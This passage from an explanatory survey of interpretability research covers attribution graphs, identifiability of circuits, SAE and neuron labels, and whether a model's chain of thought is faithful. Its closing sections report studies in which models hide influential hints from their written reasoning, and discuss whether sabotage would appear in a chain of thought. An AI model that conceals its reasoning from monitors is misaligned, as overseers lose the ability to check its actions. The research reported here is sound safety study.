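Results on small open models have since improved. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models are far simpler than Haiku, so graphs of a commercial chatbot may not have improved as much. But open models allow people outside Anthropic to use the method, and by the time of the five-organisation review, users of the Neuronpedia website had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

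### What the graphs left out

Freezing the attention patterns removed the most interesting step from many explanations. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally ends with a second "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The 2025 graph linked this output to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had read from that word. Likewise, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing B, 1945, the graph showed that it had copied "B" but not how it had picked the right option.

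Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap four months later. Before a final rescaling, the attention score between two tokens is a product of their activations. If each token's activations are a sum of features, the product expands into one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show why the model attended where it did. In the first example, the heads responded to names, particularly those of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", the model suggested other typical names for aunts. In the second, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. But error terms kept the researchers from fully tracing how the model had recognised the correct answer. They had also gone back to SAEs to follow individual heads, and this made the links through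 MLP layers less exact.

Not all analyses include attention, although Neuronpedia (2026) has launched a tool for those that do. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, froze attention patterns and so left out any effect that features had on them.

The graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because it was suppressed. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when someone already suspects what is missing, but the review from later that year still listed finding important suppressed features as an open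 problem.

Error terms can hide almost everything when a prompt is unusual. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

Another limit is that a graph explains only one output token, so a 500-word answer would need hundreds of graphs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes an attempt to train an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A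 language model acting as judge preferred the averaged SAE's features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using those features, and 95% of the time using ordinary ones. Such summaries help people find the part of a long conversation worth studying, but they don't explain how the model produced it.

Features with similar labels can also have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second mattered when the question asked for the numerical code for green. This difference showed in the later features that each one connected to. A language model given only the usual descriptions was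 only slightly better than chance at guessing which of several similar features would affect an answer. Its average error was 0.446, where random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 0. Adding the connections to the descriptions reduced the error to 0.355.

More data and larger transcoders would not necessarily correct a graph that has the wrong structure. Suppose a model's first layer computes whether A and B are both 1, and its second layer combines the result with C. When all three inputs are 1, a transcoder that followed these steps would have two active features. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single first-layer feature that responds to A, B and C together and writes the outputs of both layers. Every output is correct and the sparsity penalty can be lower, but it omits the intermediate step. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*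 demonstrates this failure in a small logical model whose true steps are known. Overwriting the first layer's result in the original model would expose the error, because the final output would change, although the graph predicts it would not.

The merged "Copenhagen" features may be a case of this in a real language model. The ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across layers, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph is unfaithful if the model really does this. For some behaviours of real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders give sharply different circuits. It is also not settled whether a replacement network is needed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) matched the original models' outputs more closely using the models' own most active neurons and a small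 trained correction.

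## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

When two tools find different circuits for the same behaviour, one tool may be wrong, or the evidence may fit both circuits equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely, given certain assumptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations, calling an explanation of a behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. In the postcode example, the lender's records alone did not make the explanation identifiable, but changing one input at a time did.

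### Two recipes for "A or B, but not both"

Suppose a network takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR. A network could compute it with either of these recipes:

- Recipe 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Recipe 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output of either recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
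| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipes produce the same output on every possible input, so testing outputs can't distinguish them, but examining activations can if the network implements its recipe cleanly. In a network with two hidden neurons, recipe 1 gives the same activations for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while recipe 2 gives different ones.

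Trained networks are often less tidy. Imagine one with four hidden neurons, one for each of the middle columns, that computes

total = ½ × [(A or B) − (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A)]

and outputs 1 if the total exceeds ¼. Someone who deletes the last two neurons finds that the first two still give the right output every time, and concludes that the network uses recipe 1. Someone who deletes the first two finds equally good evidence for recipe 2.

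An intervention on the whole network shows that both conclusions are incomplete. If the input is (1, 0) and we force the "A and B" neuron to 1, recipe 1 predicts an output of 0, but the total is ½, so the network still outputs 1. Forcing "A and not B" to 0 refutes recipe 2 in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves a similar result for a network that copies its input to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single out one explanation there, because either node alone reproduces the output, and the two circuits are the same size. Only the circuit containing both nodes correctly predicts what happens when a researcher sets each one separately.

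### Counting explanations in small networks

To find out how often ordinary training produces this kind of ambiguity, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They tried the two strategies that researchers commonly use on larger models.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A single neuron can allow several labels. If its activation is 2A + B, for example, it takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Counting the neuron as "on" above 0.5 makes it "A or B", above 1.5 makes it "A", and above 2.5 makes it "A and B". The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations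 each, or about 45,500 in total.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on this network, by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted in 159 different places.

No network had just one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had many more. In networks trained on a single logic gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted from 8 to 3,700.

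These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary neuron count as two explanations, and either half of a redundant network passes the test when run by itself. But the algorithm-first results came from interventions, so redundancy of that kind can't explain all of them.

The evidence about large models is less clear. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so it might have fewer explanations too. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. However, those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

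Later work has found the problem in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same result. The small difference doesn't matter if the model scores its answer far enough above the alternatives. The proof doesn't show that people could understand these circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that different inputs for the same task produced circuits that had different parts but could replace one another.

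The consistency of a circuit also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, were much the same across inputs but also largely the same across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied between inputs for the same task.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

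The swapping test comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm must have named intermediate variables, such as "A and B" in recipe 1. An *alignment map* says where in the activations the network stores each variable. The test, called an interchange intervention, has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on one input, but give a variable the value it would have on a second input.
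2. Run the network on the first input, but replace the activations that the map assigns to that variable with those from the second input.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. If they agree on every swap the definition allows, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

A network may spread a variable across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, so researchers usually transform the activations before choosing which parts to swap. The transformation must be reversible so that they can put the altered activations back. Most studies use a linear transformation, in effect a rotation, although the theory does not require linearity. This choice assumes that each variable has its own directions in activation space.

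*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves the network's task passes the test. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that the algorithm's steps fit the network's layout, and that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and has activations that would lead to each possible output.

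A layer that only copies A and B shows roughly why this happens. The layer doesn't represent "A and B", but a flexible map can compute "A and B" from the copies. When a swap changes that value, the map can convert the result back into activations that make the later layers give the required output. The algorithm then passes because of computation in the map rather than in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. When they used another neural network as the map, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With a linear map, accuracy roughly tracked the model's own progress on the task and came close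 to 100% only after full training.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In another task, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. The name-order map failed on names that were not in its training data. Their nonlinear maps did work on other unseen inputs, and they say they don't know why. They also note that the assumptions about layers can fail in some networks.

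Three restrictions can make a pass informative again:

- Limit the map to single neurons or linear directions. This makes sense if there is independent reason to think the network stores the variable that way. Some concepts apparently don't fit, such as the numbers that language models seem to arrange along a helix, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have partly learned the task itself.
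- Limit how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.
- Test the map on new kinds of input, such as unseen names, and on a network with random weights. A map that also succeeds on the random network tells us little about what the trained one learned.

Researchers often leave the assumptions behind their causal claims unstated. *Position* (2026), which audited papers in the field, asks them to declare these assumptions. For activation patching, they include that the circuit contains every causal pathway and that the patch activates no dormant ones. For SAEs, they include that the features are the model's own rather than an arbitrary rotation of them.

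### Features that depend on the random seed

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If SAEs find the features a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference to the features they find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder vector each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

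For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between random seeds. For a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features appeared in only one SAE. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

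SAEs trained with the simple sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell when the SAEs had more features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

A larger study suggests that the unstable features matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none. The features were much more stable than in the Llama result, but the SAEs were smaller and the matching rule was looser, because it compared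 only the patterns that features write.

The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to things like word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones.

Many of the unstable features also seemed to be different descriptions of the same thing. A point three kilometres east and one kilometre north of a town can also be reached by going 2.8 kilometres north-east and then 1.4 kilometres south-east. The two routes use different directions, but either pair of directions can locate any point on the map. Similarly, the unstable features from one SAE spanned nearly the same region of the activations as those from another. When Gerasimov and colleagues planted features in artificial data, SAEs found the shared region but not the individual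 features within it. They caution that this may not explain every unstable feature, and that the percentages depend on the thresholds they chose.

A stable feature isn't necessarily real, because a method can produce the same error every time. SAEs with the simple penalty had almost no unstable features in this study, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

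### SAEs tested against randomness

A readable label is not good evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which words had activated them. For the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. The scores were near chance only in a control where a word received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

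A random network still responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find features for particular words in it. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. They studied only one family of models and used one language model to write the labels, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Trained and random models also differ in how many features are stable across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

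In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their closest comparison, the pattern each feature adds to the SAE's output started as a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training.

| Test (higher is better) | Fully trained SAE | SAE with patterns kept near random |
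|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language spoken there. This result is the most worrying because researchers usually treat interventions as stronger evidence than labels.

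But training can still change the "near random" patterns considerably. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a pattern turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, so a component of up to 0.6 can point in a direction chosen by training. That is large compared with the cosine similarity between two random directions, which is typically only about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, the main model Korznikov and colleagues tested. When they fixed the patterns completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Trained SAEs therefore beat truly random patterns on those two tests.

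Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, mainly the most common ones. TopK recovered 43%, although in the other studies it was among the designs most sensitive to the random seed. The artificial patterns occurred independently of one another, which is unlikely in a real model, and the tests did not cover transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

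### Whether there has to be only one

Several explanations can be true at once if they describe a network at different levels. For example, "it computes XOR" and "it combines an OR with an AND" may both be true of the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. At the most detailed level, a circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

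This reply doesn't account for the results from the small networks, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level and the goal in advance and still found conflicting explanations. They suggest that such conflicts may be unavoidable, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Researchers have an advantage with neural networks because they can set any activation to any value. If two explanations predict different effects for an intervention, researchers can carry it out, preferably choosing one that neither explanation was fitted to. If the explanations agree about every intervention, choosing between them probably makes no practical difference.

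In a large model, however, the deciding intervention can be hard to find, and its result may mislead if it activates a dormant pathway.

### When the choice matters to a user

Either XOR recipe is enough to predict a network's output on ordinary inputs, but an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about both. If a language model had two separate routes to writing vulnerable code, disabling one might change nothing, and an explanation that covered only that route would be falsely reassuring.

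The choice also matters when a company has to give a regulator one account of its model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis of a circuit and traced the results through to a regulatory statement. The resulting circuits did not all work the same way, unlike the interchangeable circuits found in Pythia. A company could therefore pick the analysis with the most convenient result without doing anything obviously wrong, unless the rules required it to choose the method beforehand or report the alternatives.

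Explaining an answer by a single group of neurons needs more caution when the model is unsure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups that also produced the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident.

When the evidence fits several explanations, researchers can report all of them. Yan and colleagues do this for labels on single neurons. They repeat the labelling on many resampled sets of images and report a set of possible concepts, with a stated probability that the set includes the right one. A doctor who saw both "cloudy lungs" and "hospital markings" listed for a neuron in an X-ray model would know to check which of the two the neuron responds to.

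## Whether individual neurons can be understood directly

SAEs and transcoders have problems, including error terms, features that change with the random seed, and circuits that may belong to the SAE or transcoder rather than to the network being studied. Researchers accepted these problems because reading a network's own neurons looked hopeless. In 2023, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then predict their activity from the descriptions. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer language model were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

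Several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on individual neurons too soon. Their evidence bears on three claims: people can label a neuron, the label predicts when the neuron is active, and the labels together explain what the model does. Even perfect labels would not guarantee an explanation. In the four-neuron XOR network, every neuron had an exact label, such as "A or B", but the labels alone did not show how the network combined the neurons' outputs.

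### Circuits made of neurons

An MLP layer turns its input, a list of numbers, into a longer list whose entries are the neurons. It then mixes these into a shorter list, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between SAEs and "neurons" had used the shorter list, in which every entry blends thousands of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with the neurons themselves, using Llama 3.1 8B.

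Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their contribution to that preference, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. If *m* is the gap between the scores of the two verbs, the circuit's faithfulness score is

(*m* with only the circuit kept − *m* with every neuron averaged) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with every neuron averaged)

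If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit's neurons left unchanged, the score is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged. If the gap stays large in that test, the model has another way to choose the verb. This is the kind of redundancy that misled people about the XOR network.

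Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layer's outputs. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that calculates each neuron's contribution after freezing the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the circuits count the same neuron separately at each token.

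These small circuits explain the model's choice between "is" and "are" but not why it expected a verb, because anything that raises both scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found better evidence that neurons can be interpreted when they tried the question about the state containing Dallas on the chat version of the same model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and altering those neurons changed the answer. This supports the two-step account without relying on a transcoder whose errors might have produced it, although in a different model from Haiku.

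### The car-and-cat neuron

The belief that individual neurons can't be understood directly came partly from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a neuron that represents unrelated concepts. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that Cammarata co-wrote, also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. Researchers took both findings as evidence of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons.

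Cammarata now rejects both readings. He thinks the first neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. This is easy to test, because a V shape in a picture without a cat or a car should also activate the neuron. Storing information about a car in the dog neurons would be useful only if later neurons recovered it, and Cammarata says none do. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind superposition would require.

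He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were, even though the model size and training data were the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more mixtures of unrelated concepts.

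This result is little help to someone who has to explain a finished network, because the cleanest models had altered architectures. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although he argues that even the least readable neurons had spread into related concepts. In AlexNet, another old image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the most important neurons gave less complete explanations than the principal components, which are the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in the activations. People in a user study also found the neurons harder to understand.

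### What counts as one job

Evidence from language models is more relevant to post-hoc explanation because nobody altered those models to make them readable. Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

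A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In models like Qwen3, the activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron adds

activation × *w*

to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed pattern. A negative activation therefore adds the reverse of the pattern, which can have a meaning of its own. Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two successes.

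The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a rater who includes weak activations will count more jobs. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a connection the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text. Cammarata calls the 90% figure only a rough guide and the audits behind it preliminary.

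He thinks most remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect patterns related to ones it already detects during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The training history explains the mixture, but someone with only the finished model cannot see it. Raters may also be too generous, since a determined rater can find a link between almost any two things. Heap and colleagues got readable labels for SAE features even from networks with random weights, so the 90% would be more informative if compared with the same count for a random network.

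A neuron's effect on the output can reveal a function that is not apparent from the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about password cracking and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it raises the score of "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

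This is fairly convincing evidence that people can give most neurons in these models a sensible label. However, the rise from 1.7% to 90% overstates the progress, because the models differ and the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project scored its descriptions by how well they predicted activity, while the 90% is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main function.

### Whether the labels predict activity

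*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, tests prediction directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, while the rest stay idle. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several that mattered.

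AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the restorable damage that removing the neuron had caused.
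- A language model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and produced stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because "mentions of Colorado" would easily separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded to any western state. The 73% is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model, and a vague description would do badly. But it applies where activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues find that the descriptions become less precise as activations weaken, and argue that this matters little because the model depends mainly on the strong ones.

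To support that argument, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts chosen for each token, keeping 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, so errors on a few tokens could still be large.

### Larger models need more neurons

The 7.8% of activations that remained came from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the test found how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times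 as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

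For a person trying to follow the computation, the number matters more than the share. At one label per second, reading the 286,000 labels for a single token would take more than three days.

Goodfire's own result also looks less sparse when the count includes the neurons in a shared expert, which processes every token and which the test left unchanged. On that count, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Keeping 12% could have been enough if the test had ranked all of them together.

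The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only one kind of token can hardly respond to others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. Inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata's 90% estimate had yet to be tested.

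### From labels to behaviour

The evidence that neuron labels can explain a model's behaviour is limited to narrow cases such as verb agreement and state capitals. In other cases, the number of neurons involved is a serious obstacle. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. Someone could read the labels to see which concepts the model used, but would still have to work out how those concepts produced the answer.

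Single neurons may also be too small a unit of analysis. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from neurons that tend to be active together in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. These features were better than SAE features at steering the models' output, and related features reused the same combinations of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", but they note that learned features still score higher than single neurons on standard tests of interpretability.

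Critics of the essay mostly doubted that it changed the larger problem. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression. The companion paper, published after these comments, addresses part of Potts's complaint by testing labels experimentally. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what most neurons respond to and still understand almost none of the computations they carry out together.

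Labels can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

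For a safety auditor, the choice of test text matters most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for gibberish, for patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A "Colorado" label might fail that test on a question about Denver, because anyone can guess that Colorado is involved. A label would be much more informative if it warned of vulnerable code when nothing in the prompt suggested it.

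## Explanations given in words by language models

A few sentences about what a model was doing would be easier to use than thousands of neuron labels. One source is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that most leading models write out before they answer. People can also ask a model for its reasons afterwards, or have a separate system translate its activations into words. These explanations all tend to sound plausible, because language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true.

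### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is part of how a model reaches its answer, as well as a commentary on the process. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a token. But each token it writes becomes input for later tokens, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Activations carry information besides the text, and nothing forces a model to write down everything that influences it.

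In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how much models leave out of their written reasoning. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

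These figures show that written reasoning often omits something that affected the answer. The rest of the reasoning could still be true, since a model might have narrowed the options down to two as it described and then used the hint to choose between them. A model that mentions the hint may also not have used it in the way it described. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how it works inside.

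Another kind of test alters the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt a step, it probably did not depend on that step, although the model may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments produced the "yes". Models trained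 to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

A model doesn't need to reason to use a hint that gives the answer, so it has little need to write about the hint. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a 2025 reply called *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They gave models hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote out the steps. On this view, the original experiments tested the cases where written reasoning is least informative. A complicated plan to sabotage software would be more like the difficult hints.

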